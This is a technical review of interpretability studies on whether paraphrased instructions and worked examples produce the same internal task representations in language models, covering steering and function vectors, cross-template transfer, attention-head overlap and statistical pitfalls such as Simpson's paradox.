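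Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, give further evidence that a shift can change the task. Their prompts list facts about which points in a small network are connected, and the instruction specifies which fact to read. They took the average difference between the states for "read fact 2" and "read fact 1" and added it at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, from the position that specifies the fact onwards. The models switched to reading the second fact even though the instruction still specified the first, and the same attention heads in later layers became more responsive to changes in the second fact. A shift in one layer can therefore lead to changes in later layers that are not shifts. This may be why a shift can alter behaviour without regrouping the inputs at the layer where it is applied.

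### Testing the maps on paraphrases

For the paraphrase test, Cheng and Kriegeskorte kept prompt A and the original prompt B and wrote three rewordings of B. They fitted each map from the states under A to the states under one rewording. Then they applied it to new inputs under A and compared the result with the states under the original B:

R²(k, i) = (‖X_B − X_A‖² − ‖X_B − f(k, i)(X_A)‖²) / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

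X_A and X_B are the states under the two original prompts, and f(k, i) is map k fitted with rewording i. For comparison, each map was also fitted and scored on the original B. If a rewording changes the states in the same way as the original B, the two scores should match.

The test covered two combinations of model and dataset. Llama3-8B-Instruct received the stories; prompt A was a question about topic and prompt B a question about emotion. Its scores for the rewordings closely followed those for the original wording in all but the earliest layers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B received photographs and versions of them in the styles of various artists; prompt A was a question about the scene and prompt B a question about artistic style. Its scores for the rewordings approached those for the original mainly in the deeper layers, so the earlier layers depended more on the exact wording.

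This is direct evidence that different wordings can change the model's internal states in much the same way across a whole set of inputs. It is stronger evidence than a high cosine similarity between two average vectors, because the map has to predict the states for individual stories it was not fitted on.

The mismatch in early layers is harder to interpret. The formula divides by the distance between the states under A and B, which is tiny in early layers. A small difference between two wordings can therefore lower the score a lot there but hardly affect it in later layers. Some of the apparent convergence with depth may reflect the growing distance between the two tasks' states.

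A rewording can also score high without making the model group the stories by emotion. Suppose that in the invented example a poor rewording moves every state by (8.5, 1.5) but leaves the stories grouped by topic. A map fitted with that rewording would score 0.94 against the original B, and the best map fitted with B itself would score 1, so their curves would look close. Cheng and Kriegeskorte plot a separate curve for each map, which makes such a failure easier to spot, but they give no figures for the gaps between the curves. They also did not repeat the grouping and behaviour tests with the rewordings.

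Another useful control would be a map fitted with a different question about the same stories, such as one about their writing style. Part of the shift from A to B might occur with any new question, and this control would show how much of the score is specific to emotion. The evidence is also narrow, with three rewordings for each of two questions, both of which ask about a single attribute. None of the rewordings is known to make the model fail, so the test can't show whether the match still holds when a paraphrase does.

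The maps also depend on the inputs. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps for Llama3-8B-Instruct on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the shift explained much less of the change in deep layers. Maps fitted on the passages transferred better to the stories. Researchers who compare two wordings on different inputs may therefore mistake a difference between datasets for an effect of wording.

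### Whether wordings converge with depth

Other layer-by-layer comparisons seem to show the opposite. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* compared 12 templates for multiple-choice questions in 11 models of up to four billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the states for two templates grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Vectors scaled to length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so these are raw distances that partly reflect the length of the vectors. The templates also don't all end in the same token, which can add to the distance.

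The two findings are compatible, because the gap between two wordings can grow while shrinking relative to the gap between two tasks. For example, if the gap between wordings grows from 1 to 70 while the gap between tasks grows from 2 to 700, the first gap falls from half of the second to a tenth. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's score is sensitive to this ratio, whereas *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* reports only the gap between wordings.

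Distance also depends on the kind of change. In most of the models and datasets, typing errors moved the states further than stray spaces, punctuation and capital letters did, and these moved them further than synonyms did. A typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, so a large distance may reflect a difference in spelling more than a difference in the task.

Some of this distance affects the output. On one set of science questions, the log-probability that Qwen1.5-4B gave to the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between wordings. Replacing one wording's internal state with the other's reduced the difference to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three quarters of the way through. Part of this steady fall is expected, because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the original wording can still have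 an effect.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 400 simple games under 15 different directives and compared the model's internal states under each with those under a default directive. It used centred kernel alignment, a measure that ignores shifts, rotations and uniform scaling and equals 1 when two sets of states are otherwise arranged identically. The alignment stayed between 0.983 and 0.999 up to layer 8 but fell to between 0.568 and 0.969 by layer 28. A shift alone can't explain this drop. However, the directives may differ in what they ask for as well as in wording, in which case the model should treat them differently.

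Paraphrases of ordinary sentences follow a different pattern. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared pairs such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, by checking whether a sentence and its paraphrase had the same nearest neighbours among the other sentences. Similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B showed the same general pattern. *TokDrift* (2025) reports a similar pattern for computer code rewritten without changing its meaning, although a few changes in spacing kept similarity low even in the middle layers.

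These results make a shared middle stage plausible for instructions too, but an instruction determines what the model does with content, while a sentence supplies the content. High similarity in the middle layers also doesn't guarantee that wording no longer matters there. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers had the most trouble identifying the input words from states around the middle of the network, yet the failures the study attributes to wording were most common in those same layers.

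The result also depends on where in the text the internal state is measured. In *Identity as Attractor* (2026), paraphrases of a document describing an AI agent's identity lay closer together than control documents in Llama and Gemma models, but not when only the last token's state was measured. The study's explanation is that this state mostly reflects what comes next in the text. A short question differs from a long document in this respect because it ends where the model has to start answering.

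Differences between wordings can also leave the model's answer unchanged. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives an example of two templates that differ only in letter case, as in "Answer" and "ANSWER". The model chose the correct option, D, both times, although many of the effects the study attributes to combinations of input words changed in size or sign.

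### When the states are well organised but the answer is wrong

A model may separate the possible answers well inside and still fail to produce the right one. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with tasks such as naming the emotion of a sentence. They measured how well a set of states separates the categories with a quantity called manifold capacity:

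α = P / D*

α is P divided by D*, where P is the number of categories and D* is roughly the number of randomly chosen dimensions at which a flat boundary can separate one category from the rest. If five emotions become separable in 10 dimensions, α is 0.5, and if they need 20, it is 0.25.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a written instruction raised the capacity at the last token from about layer 8 onwards, compared with the sentence alone. The instruction had little effect on the states at the sentence's own tokens, which supports measuring the effects of instructions at the last token.

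When Kirsanov and colleagues used worked examples instead of an instruction, the model's internal states and its answers did not match. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which five examples the prompt contained, yet the capacity at the final layer barely changed. Even in the least accurate runs, the model separated the emotions better than it did with the instruction, but its output layer did not convert that separation into the right words.

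A bad paraphrase could fail in the same way, but Kirsanov and colleagues did not test this because they used only one wording of each instruction. Capacity measures only how separable the categories are, so two prompts can have the same capacity even if their states point in different directions. The output layer is the same for every prompt, so it may be able to decode only one prompt's states.

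Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, found less regular effects in three older, much smaller models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They wrote five templates for each of four classification tasks and made five more from random words. For each template they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct label from the model's states. Templates for the right task did not consistently produce better probes than templates for other tasks, and random words sometimes helped.

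Some templates for the same task are not paraphrases of each other. For example, "Is this a toxic comment?" and "Do you consider this comment to be respectful?" call for opposite answers. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also caution that their results may not apply to larger models trained to follow instructions.

In a further test with BERT, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy computed the states for the template and the comment separately and averaged the two, so the template could only add the same shift to every comment's state. The choice of template then made almost no difference to the probe scores, which stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 with states from the last layer and between 60.10 and 60.13 with states from the layer before it. This is compatible with Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that a shift can change a model's answers, because Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy trained a new probe for each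 template, and each probe could adjust to the shift. A language model's later layers have the same weights for every prompt, so a shift can change their output.

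## Can a vector taken from one wording do the work of another?

Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps show that two wordings can change a model's internal states in much the same way, but not that the model could use the change from one wording while answering a prompt in another. Nadaf tested this by extracting a function vector from prompts in one template, adding it to prompts in a different template for the same task, and checking the answers.

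### Swapping vectors between templates

The twelve tasks were antonyms, synonyms, categories, capital cities, English-to-Spanish translation, the colours of objects, past tenses, plurals, upper case, first letters, reversing a word, and reversing the sentiment of a phrase. Each task had eight templates, two in each of four styles. For antonyms, they include a plain sentence ("The opposite of {X} is"), something like computer code ("antonym({X}) ="), a question ("What is the antonym of {X}?") and a formal phrase ("Antonym relation: {X} maps to"). The vector from each template can be applied to the other seven, which makes 56 ordered pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 across the six models, which were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

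Nadaf extracted each template's vector by the subtraction described earlier, using 15 inputs with and without five worked examples before them. Nadaf then inserted each vector into 50 prompts in the same template and 50 in each of the others, all without examples. An answer usually counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the next five tokens.

The table shows results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. It leaves out the categories, word reversal and sentiment reversal tasks, where vectors scored below 0.10 even under their own template.

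| Task | No vector | Five examples | Vector from same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| Capital city | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Object colour | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.845 | 0.887 |
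| Upper case | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.413 | 0.348 |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.357 | 0.340 |

For most tasks, a vector taken from another wording works about as well as the template's own. But for some tasks, the proportional loss is larger once the accuracy without any vector is subtracted. In English-to-Spanish translation, the template's own vector raises accuracy by 0.273 and one from another wording raises it by only 0.096, so about two thirds of the benefit is lost. The past-tense task keeps about three quarters of the benefit, the capital-cities task keeps 94 percent, and the antonym task keeps all of it. These fractions are approximate because the baselines come from separate runs.

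Nadaf attributes the loss in Spanish to a few templates that produce weak vectors. The Spanish task also stands out in a patching test. Nadaf steered the model with the wrong template's vector and replaced the state at one layer with the state from a run that used the right one. In five of the six models, this restored perfect accuracy on past tenses at some layer. For Spanish it never recovered more than 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.833 in the table.

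Whether two templates shared a style made no statistically significant difference in any of the six models. In the base Llama model, vectors moved between templates of the same style averaged 0.424, and those moved between styles averaged 0.438. The gaps in the other models were at most 0.031. A vector from "antonym({X}) =" is therefore about as useful in a question as a vector from another question would be. The comparison isn't very sensitive, though, because only eight of the 56 pairs per task share a style, and the averages mix easy tasks with tasks on which no vector works.

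Individual templates mattered far more than styles. For upper case, the vector from "The uppercase version of {X} is" scored 0.90 under its own template, and the one from "{X} in uppercase is" scored 0.00. For antonyms, capitals, plurals and upper case, the weakest template was the only one that starts with the input word, a difference in word order that a competent reader would hardly notice.

A template that scores poorly with its own vector can still do better when paired with other templates. "{X} in plural form is" scored only 0.16 with its own vector, but the average over all 56 plural pairs was 0.887. The 14 pairs that include this template must have averaged at least about 0.55, because the other 42 could have averaged at most 1.00. Either its vector works better in other prompts, or other vectors work better in its prompts, or both.

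This qualifies Nadaf's conclusion that transfer fails mainly because the source vector is poor. That conclusion is based on a correlation between a vector's score under its own template and its score under others, which is high in every model (0.80 to 0.93). But the correlation seems to pool all the tasks, so part of it may only reflect differences in task difficulty, such as plurals being easier than synonyms.

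All six models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and vectors don't work equally well in every model. *Steering off Course* tested function vectors, task vectors and a third method on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement.

### What the transfer scores measure

Both sides of the subtraction use the same template, so much of what the template contributes cancels. In an invented example, the first number in a state reflects the wording, the second reflects the strength of the task signal, and the third reflects whether examples are present.

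| Template | Without examples | With examples | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 2, 0) | (5, 6, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| Second | (−5, 1, 0) | (−5, 6, 1) | (0, 5, 1) |

The two states without examples have a cosine similarity of −0.84, but the vectors have a similarity of 0.999. The subtraction removes both the wording and the task signal that the wording supplied by itself (the 2 and the 1), leaving what the examples contributed. In practice, the cancellation is less exact, because a prompt with five examples repeats the template six times. Even so, the transfer results mostly concern what examples add to a worded request. We can't infer from them whether the two requests would have produced the same task representation without examples, which is the usual situation when someone rewords an instruction.

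The receiving prompts also specify the task already. "The opposite of hot is" calls for an antonym, and nearly half of the antonym prompts succeed without a vector. On other tasks, prompts without a vector almost always fail, but this can't be mainly because the model lacks the information. The base Llama model answers 8 percent of capital-city prompts correctly without examples and 84 percent with five, and examples about other countries don't supply the capital of France. They may only show that a short answer should come next. The same effect may explain why the Mistral base model goes from 0.02 to 0.740 on antonyms when Nadaf adds a vector.

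A signal meaning "answer now, in one word" would transfer easily between templates, but it would also transfer between tasks. A researcher could test for such a signal by adding the plural vector to antonym prompts and checking whether antonyms improve. Nadaf's baselines, prompts with no vector and prompts with five examples, can't distinguish this signal from a task representation. Other experiments make it unlikely that vectors carry only this signal. For instance, Hendel and colleagues made a model switch from past tenses to "-ing" forms by inserting a different task vector. The signal could still account for part of the gain in Nadaf's scores.

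The choice of settings also inflates the scores. Each score is the best result from at least eight strengths at each of 16 or 21 layers, all measured on the same 50 prompts. If the true accuracy is 0.50, a score from 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.07, so the best of more than a hundred settings will probably look better than it is. This raises the scores for both matched and borrowed vectors, but not the baseline. The best layer may also differ between templates, so a high score shows that a vector can work in the new prompt at some setting, not that it is interchangeable with the original.

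*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used stricter controls to study transfer between sets of symbols. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to give the next, previous or mirror-image item in a cycle of 16 items, written as binary numbers, integers or letters. Shan took the state for "the number before 3", subtracted the state for "the number after 3", and added the difference to a prompt asking for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the operation, the model's answer should shift from "j" towards "h". Shan compared this effect with the effects of a difference between the wrong operations and of 32 random vectors of the same length. Shan fixed the layers before opening a second batch of data.

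Of 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbol sets and operations, one passed in both batches. It transferred "previous" from integers to letters under a wording that spelled out the full procedure. The same transfer under a shorter, relational wording did not pass in both. Only 12 combinations in the first batch and six in the second met the accuracy requirements for the intervention test, so this result isn't evidence that transfer usually fails. It does show that fixing the layers and including the wrong operation among the controls can make a claim much narrower.

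### Similar vectors are not much better at standing in for each other

Nadaf found that, once the task is known, how closely two templates' vectors point in the same direction adds little to predictions of how well each vector works in the other's prompts. A regression predicted transfer accuracy first from the task alone, then from the task and the vectors' cosine similarity. The task alone explained between 40.2 and 58.5 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Adding cosine similarity raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points, with the largest gain in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

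That regression fits one slope for all twelve tasks, so a positive correlation in one task can offset a negative one in another. Correlations within tasks vary. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, similarity and transfer had a correlation of +0.589 for object colours. In the base Llama model, the correlation was +0.053 for antonyms and −0.510 for categories, but vectors for categories hardly work, and Nadaf treats the negative result as an artefact of scores close to zero. Similarity may therefore be of some use for particular tasks, but each task would have to be tested first.

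The thousands of high-similarity failures mentioned in the first section also need careful interpretation because Nadaf counted every ordered pair of templates once per layer. Each model has only 672 such pairs, but this method gives 10,752 cases in a Llama model. Two vectors can also be nearly parallel at a layer where no vector would have worked. In the base Llama model, 74.5 percent of the cases with a similarity above 0.80 had a transfer accuracy below 0.40, compared with 34.9 percent in the instruction-tuned Gemma model.

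Nadaf tested whether such failures are more common than chance by randomly re-pairing the similarities and accuracies within each task 1,000 times. The base Gemma model had significantly more failures than the shuffled data on six of the twelve tasks, the instruction-tuned Gemma model on three, the two other base models on one each, and the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models on none. So on most tasks, highly similar vectors fail about as often as vectors in general.

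Agreement across all eight templates is also a poor sign of whether a task's vectors will work. Nadaf measured how much of the variation among a task's eight vectors lies along a single direction. The share was highest for reversing a word, at 80 percent on average across models, although vectors for that task mostly don't work. It was 42 percent for object colours, a task whose vectors often work.

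### How pooling tasks created a false correlation

In an earlier, smaller study of three tasks on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf found that transfer accuracy tended to fall as cosine similarity rose, but this pattern was much weaker or reversed within individual tasks. The correlation was −0.572 across all 2,688 cases, where −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as similarity rises. Within tasks, it was −0.152 for antonyms, −0.099 for upper case and +0.253 for reversing sentiment.

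Combining groups can produce a trend that none of them shows, a phenomenon known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose there are two tasks with three template pairs each:

| Task | Cosine similarity | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Within each task, accuracy rises with similarity in a straight line, so the correlation is +1. Across all six pairs, the average similarity is 0.55 and the average accuracy is 0.4. The products of each pair's deviations from these two averages sum to −0.41. The squared deviations sum to 0.415 for similarity and 0.58 for accuracy, so the pooled correlation is −0.41 / √(0.415 × 0.58) ≈ −0.84. It is negative only because task B has more similar vectors than task A but lower accuracy. Subtracting each task's own averages before pooling brings the correlation back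 to +1.

Something similar happened in the three-task study, where antonym vectors reached an accuracy of 0.573 under their own templates, compared with 0.000 for upper-case vectors and 0.021 for sentiment-reversal vectors. The vectors for the two failing tasks were more alike than the antonym vectors. Of the 438 cases with high similarity and low accuracy, 428 came from the failing tasks and ten from antonyms. Nadaf suggests that when extraction misses the task, the vector mainly captures formatting, which varies less between templates.

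In the larger study, which covered twelve tasks and six models, the pooled correlations ranged from −0.199 to +0.126. This study also changed the templates, which had shared surface forms across tasks in the smaller study. Upper-case vectors now reached 0.413 in the same base Llama model, so their earlier failure wasn't a fixed property of the task. A low score for a task can result from the eight wordings a researcher happened to choose.

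### What the logit lens can and can't read

Nadaf had expected vectors to fail where the model lacked the information needed for the answer, and used the logit lens to look for that information in runs without a vector. A task counted as readable in a model if the first token of the correct answer appeared among the lens's top ten words at any layer for more than 10 percent of inputs. It counted as steerable if vectors scored above 0.10 under their own templates. Of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models, 58 were both, three were only readable, and one was neither. The other ten were steerable even though the lens found the answer for at most 10 percent of inputs.

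The most striking of these ten cases is the capital-city task in the base Llama model. A vector at layer 4 produced 88 percent correct answers under the best template, but the lens never found the answer for more than 5.6 percent of inputs. With the vector in place, that figure rose to only 7.8 percent. Nadaf concludes that the vector carries an instruction in a form the lens can't read, and that later layers execute it.

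However, the accuracy score of 88 percent doesn't quite match the lens reading of 7.8 percent. At the last layer, the lens reading is the model's own next-token prediction, so if a steered model is about to write "Paris", then "Paris" should be among the top ten words. The gap suggests that the model often writes something else first, such as a space, or that the lens test looked for a different token for the same word. Neither would lower the accuracy score, because the answer can appear anywhere in five tokens.

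Nadaf trained a small neural network to find the answers, and it succeeded in five of the ten cases. Comparing it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers exposed one misleading result. On object colours, the real network had the right colour in its top ten at least 82 percent of the time, but the shuffled one did as well or better because there are only a few common colours to choose from. So researchers can't rely on reading words off a model's states to tell whether two paraphrases set up the same task, because a failure to find the answer may reflect the method more than the model.

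### Different directions with similar effects

The steering vectors in the first section, which differed in direction but had much the same effect, come from *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). They encourage Llama 2 7B Chat to show a behaviour, such as accepting changes to its goals. The experiments used seven types of prompt, one for each combination of one or more of these ingredients: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer letter already filled in.

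Sampling noise does not explain the differences between the vectors, because with 200 or more training questions, repeated draws of the same prompt type gave vectors with similarities above 0.99. Part of the difference comes from where the researchers measured the model's state. They recorded it at the answer letter when the prompt included the answer, and otherwise just before the model had to answer, when it has a different task to perform.

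On average across 36 datasets, the vectors from all seven prompt types moved answers in the intended direction. But they pushed the answer the wrong way on about a third of individual test questions, and on half of them in some datasets. Two vectors with equal averages might therefore help with different questions. Braun and colleagues also used cosine similarity to show that a vector worked better when the differences for individual training questions within a dataset pointed the same way. Nadaf's results don't contradict this, because it measures how consistent the data are under one type of prompt, not how alike two types are.

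Vectors for behaviours of this kind may transfer less well between wordings than vectors for simple word tasks. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) for the finding that steering often generalises poorly even to minor rephrasing. Vectors transferred best when the model already showed the behaviour without them, which is also the case for many of Nadaf's prompts.

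Nadaf points to a more extreme case from Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all made a small Qwen model write code. They started with one vector that had this effect at layer 8, then trained others to produce the same state at layer 16, forcing each to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The new vectors had to be longer, about 20 units at first compared with 7 for the original, and some lost the effect when shortened to 7.

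A single shared direction could explain only part of this. The squared cosine similarities between any one direction and a set of mutually orthogonal vectors sum to at most 1. If 800 such vectors are equally similar to one "write code" direction, each has a cosine similarity of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, with it. Longer vectors would help compensate for such a small similarity. The training also guarantees that the vectors' effects converge by layer 16, so vectors that look unrelated at one layer can lead to nearly the same state eight layers later.

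Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that behaviour can't single out one vector. They use a first-order approximation like the one in the first section, here for a small addition αv to a state h:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

The matrix J gives the rate at which each output score changes with each number in the state. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect on the scores. Suppose a state has two numbers and there is one output score, with J = (2, −1). The vector v = (1, 0) raises the score by 2. Adding n = (1, 2) changes the score by 2 − 2 = 0. So v − 10n = (−9, −20) also raises the score by −18 + 20 = 2, although its cosine similarity with v is −0.41.

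The algebra is sound, but it applies only to small additions and only if such an n exists. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Only experiments can show how common such vectors are in real models, and the experiments are less conclusive than the proof. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to vectors for traits such as politeness, and automatic classifiers' scores for the text barely changed. But the random vectors had length 1, and an addition that short might have little effect in any direction.

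When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, the output scores moved 54 to 105 percent as far as steering had moved them. They stress that this was still less than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry predicts most of that difference, because adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the state by one length, while replacing a vector with a perpendicular one moves it by √2 lengths. If every direction mattered equally, adding would therefore change the scores 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as replacing. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so it is more plausible for Llama that some directions matter less.

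They also compared two ways of extracting a vector from the same prompts: subtracting averages and finding the direction in which the states vary most. The two vectors in each pair had a similarity between −0.54 and +0.32 but produced similar classifier scores. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions produced nearly the same result. This is good evidence for equivalence only if both vectors changed the sentiment noticeably, since two vectors that do nothing would also get similar scores.

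Tracing a vector's effects after it is added avoids this problem. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) did this for refusal vectors obtained by different methods and found that they act through similar pathways involving about 10 percent of the model's connections.

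## Do instructions and worked examples lead to the same representation?

Nadaf's vectors capture what worked examples add to an instruction. Isolating what the instruction contributes by itself requires a vector from a prompt with no examples. Davidson and colleagues extracted such vectors, which they call instruction function vectors, and compared them with function vectors from worked examples of the same tasks. This is a hard test of whether a model represents a task in one common form, because an instruction and a list of examples differ far more than two paraphrases do.

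### Building a vector from an instruction

Todd and colleagues' method needs prompts that convey the task and matching prompts that don't. To get a range of wordings, Davidson and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-405B some input-output pairs and asked it to work out the task and write ten prompts for a smaller model. They did this 20 times per task for short prompts of up to ten words and 20 times for longer ones. For antonyms, the short prompts included "Reverse the semantic meaning" and "Identify the antithesis of this word". For each model, they then kept the five short and five long prompts that gave the highest accuracy.

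Todd and colleagues spoiled their prompts by shuffling the answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced it with one of three kinds of uninformative text, chosen to have about the same length as the instruction and about the same probability under the model. For "Create an opposing term", the replacements included these:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
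| Tokens sampled from the model | "Success bearings line example" |
| Text from Wikipedia | "In normal gas exchange" |
| An instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" |

Each prompt continued with the input word and ended in "A:", as the prompts with examples did, so the last tokens matched. Davidson and colleagues then scored each head by its causal indirect effect, using uninformative text in place of the shuffled examples. They took the 20 heads with the largest effects, averaged each head's output over prompts with real instructions, and summed these averages to get the instruction function vector.

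The top heads differed little between the three replacements. Larger differences were possible because a head that only signals that there is some task to do could help after random tokens but would add little after "Provide the plural version", which already conveys this. Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all three replacements and both lengths.

They ran the comparison on about 50 simple tasks and 12 Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They left out six classification tasks because the generated instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer.

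### How well instruction vectors work

Davidson and colleagues added each vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. On prompts with neither an instruction nor examples, instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. Written instructions raised accuracy considerably more. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 8 percent without any instructions and 85 percent with its five best.

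Vectors from examples reached higher accuracy than vectors from instructions, but in an easier test. Davidson and colleagues added the example vectors to prompts containing ten examples with shuffled answers, which still show the model what an answer looks like. When they swapped the tests, accuracy fell for both kinds of vector, and it fell more for the instruction vectors.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Its instruction vector worked poorly at layer 11, the standard layer. It worked best at layer 15, while the example vector worked best at layer 8.

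### How many heads the two prompt types share

The lists of the top twenty heads for instructions and for examples share seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Most heads on each list are missing from the other, but the overlap is at least ten times what chance would produce. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 in all, so two random lists of 20 would share 20 × 20 / 672 ≈ 0.6 heads on average. The same calculation gives 0.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. The partial overlap fits the conclusion of Davidson and colleagues that models use different but partly overlapping mechanisms for the two prompt types.

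Counting only the top 20 heads is more of a problem for instructions than for examples. In the four main models, the average effect of the top 20 heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for examples as for instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that the models use more heads to process instructions. When many heads have similar small effects, the 25th head may matter almost as much as the 20th, but an overlap count limited to the top 20 leaves it out.

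Scoring heads one at a time could also miss heads that work only in combination. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found a combined effect of this kind with whole residual-stream states in OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They saved the state at the last token of an instruction, before the model had read the input word, and inserted it into a run where a filler token replaced the instruction. Inserting the states from two layers together improved the rank of the correct answer by more than the sum of the two separate improvements.

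Part of this result may come from the scale, which is one divided by the answer's rank. Suppose each state alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, a gain of 0.09, and both together move it to rank 1. The joint gain is 0.99, far more than the 0.18 sum of the separate gains, even though each step improves the rank tenfold. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues also saw the effect in the raw output scores, where this explanation does not apply. If attention heads combine this way, ranking them one at a time would underrate some of them, possibly including heads that instructions and examples share.

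Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, used a method that considers all the heads at once. They multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and tuned these numbers by gradient descent to minimise

loss on the prompts to keep − loss on the prompts to forget

with an added pressure to switch heads off. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, so the tuning preserves one type of prompt and damages the other. Nam and colleagues tuned the numbers on five tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested them on a sixth. For singular to plural, the results were:

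| Prompts to keep | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 98% → 92% | 98% → 0% |
| Instructions | 98% → 0% | 98% → 21% |

The model can therefore still perform a task from examples after losing heads it needs for instructions, but in this task the reverse is much less true. Accuracy held up in four of the six tasks when the aim was to preserve performance with examples, and in three when the aim was to preserve it with instructions.

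This supports the idea of partly separate mechanisms, with two reservations. First, the instruction prompts also contained one worked example. Second, the objective rewards any way of making the unwanted prompts fail, including switching off heads that help the model read a long list of pairs, even if those heads carry no information about the task.

### Heads from one prompt type, activations from the other

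A function vector depends on which heads it includes and which prompts their outputs are averaged over. Davidson and colleagues separated these choices by selecting heads with one prompt type and taking the activations from the other. They borrowed the idea from brain imaging, where researchers may use one task to locate a region and then record its activity during another.

All the mixed vectors, which combined heads from one kind of prompt with activations from the other, did worse than the ordinary ones. Accuracy mostly fell less when the heads came from instructions and the activations from examples than in the reverse case, although the base models showed no such advantage on prompts with shuffled examples. Vectors built from the heads with the smallest effects did no better than no vector, so an arbitrary set of heads would not have worked.

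Davidson and colleagues suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability. On their account, the heads for instructions play a minor part in inferring a task from examples, while the heads for examples are less useful for instructions. However, the two mixed vectors differ in their activations as well as their heads. If examples produce a stronger task signal in most heads, a vector with activations from examples would do better regardless of which prompt type was used to select the heads.

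Davidson and colleagues also measured how much each set of heads helps with the other prompt type. The table gives the average causal indirect effect per head, in percentage points.

| Model | Example heads on example prompts | Instruction heads on example prompts | Instruction heads on instruction prompts | Example heads on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
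| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads help more on example prompts than example heads help on instruction prompts, which Davidson and colleagues take as support for their account. But the strongest heads generally have larger effects on example prompts. It may be fairer to compare each set of heads with the set identified from the type of prompt being tested. Instruction heads have 16 to 25 percent of the example heads' effect on example prompts, while example heads have 28 to 50 percent of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. By this measure, example heads are more versatile, which also fits the plural task in Nam and colleagues' study.

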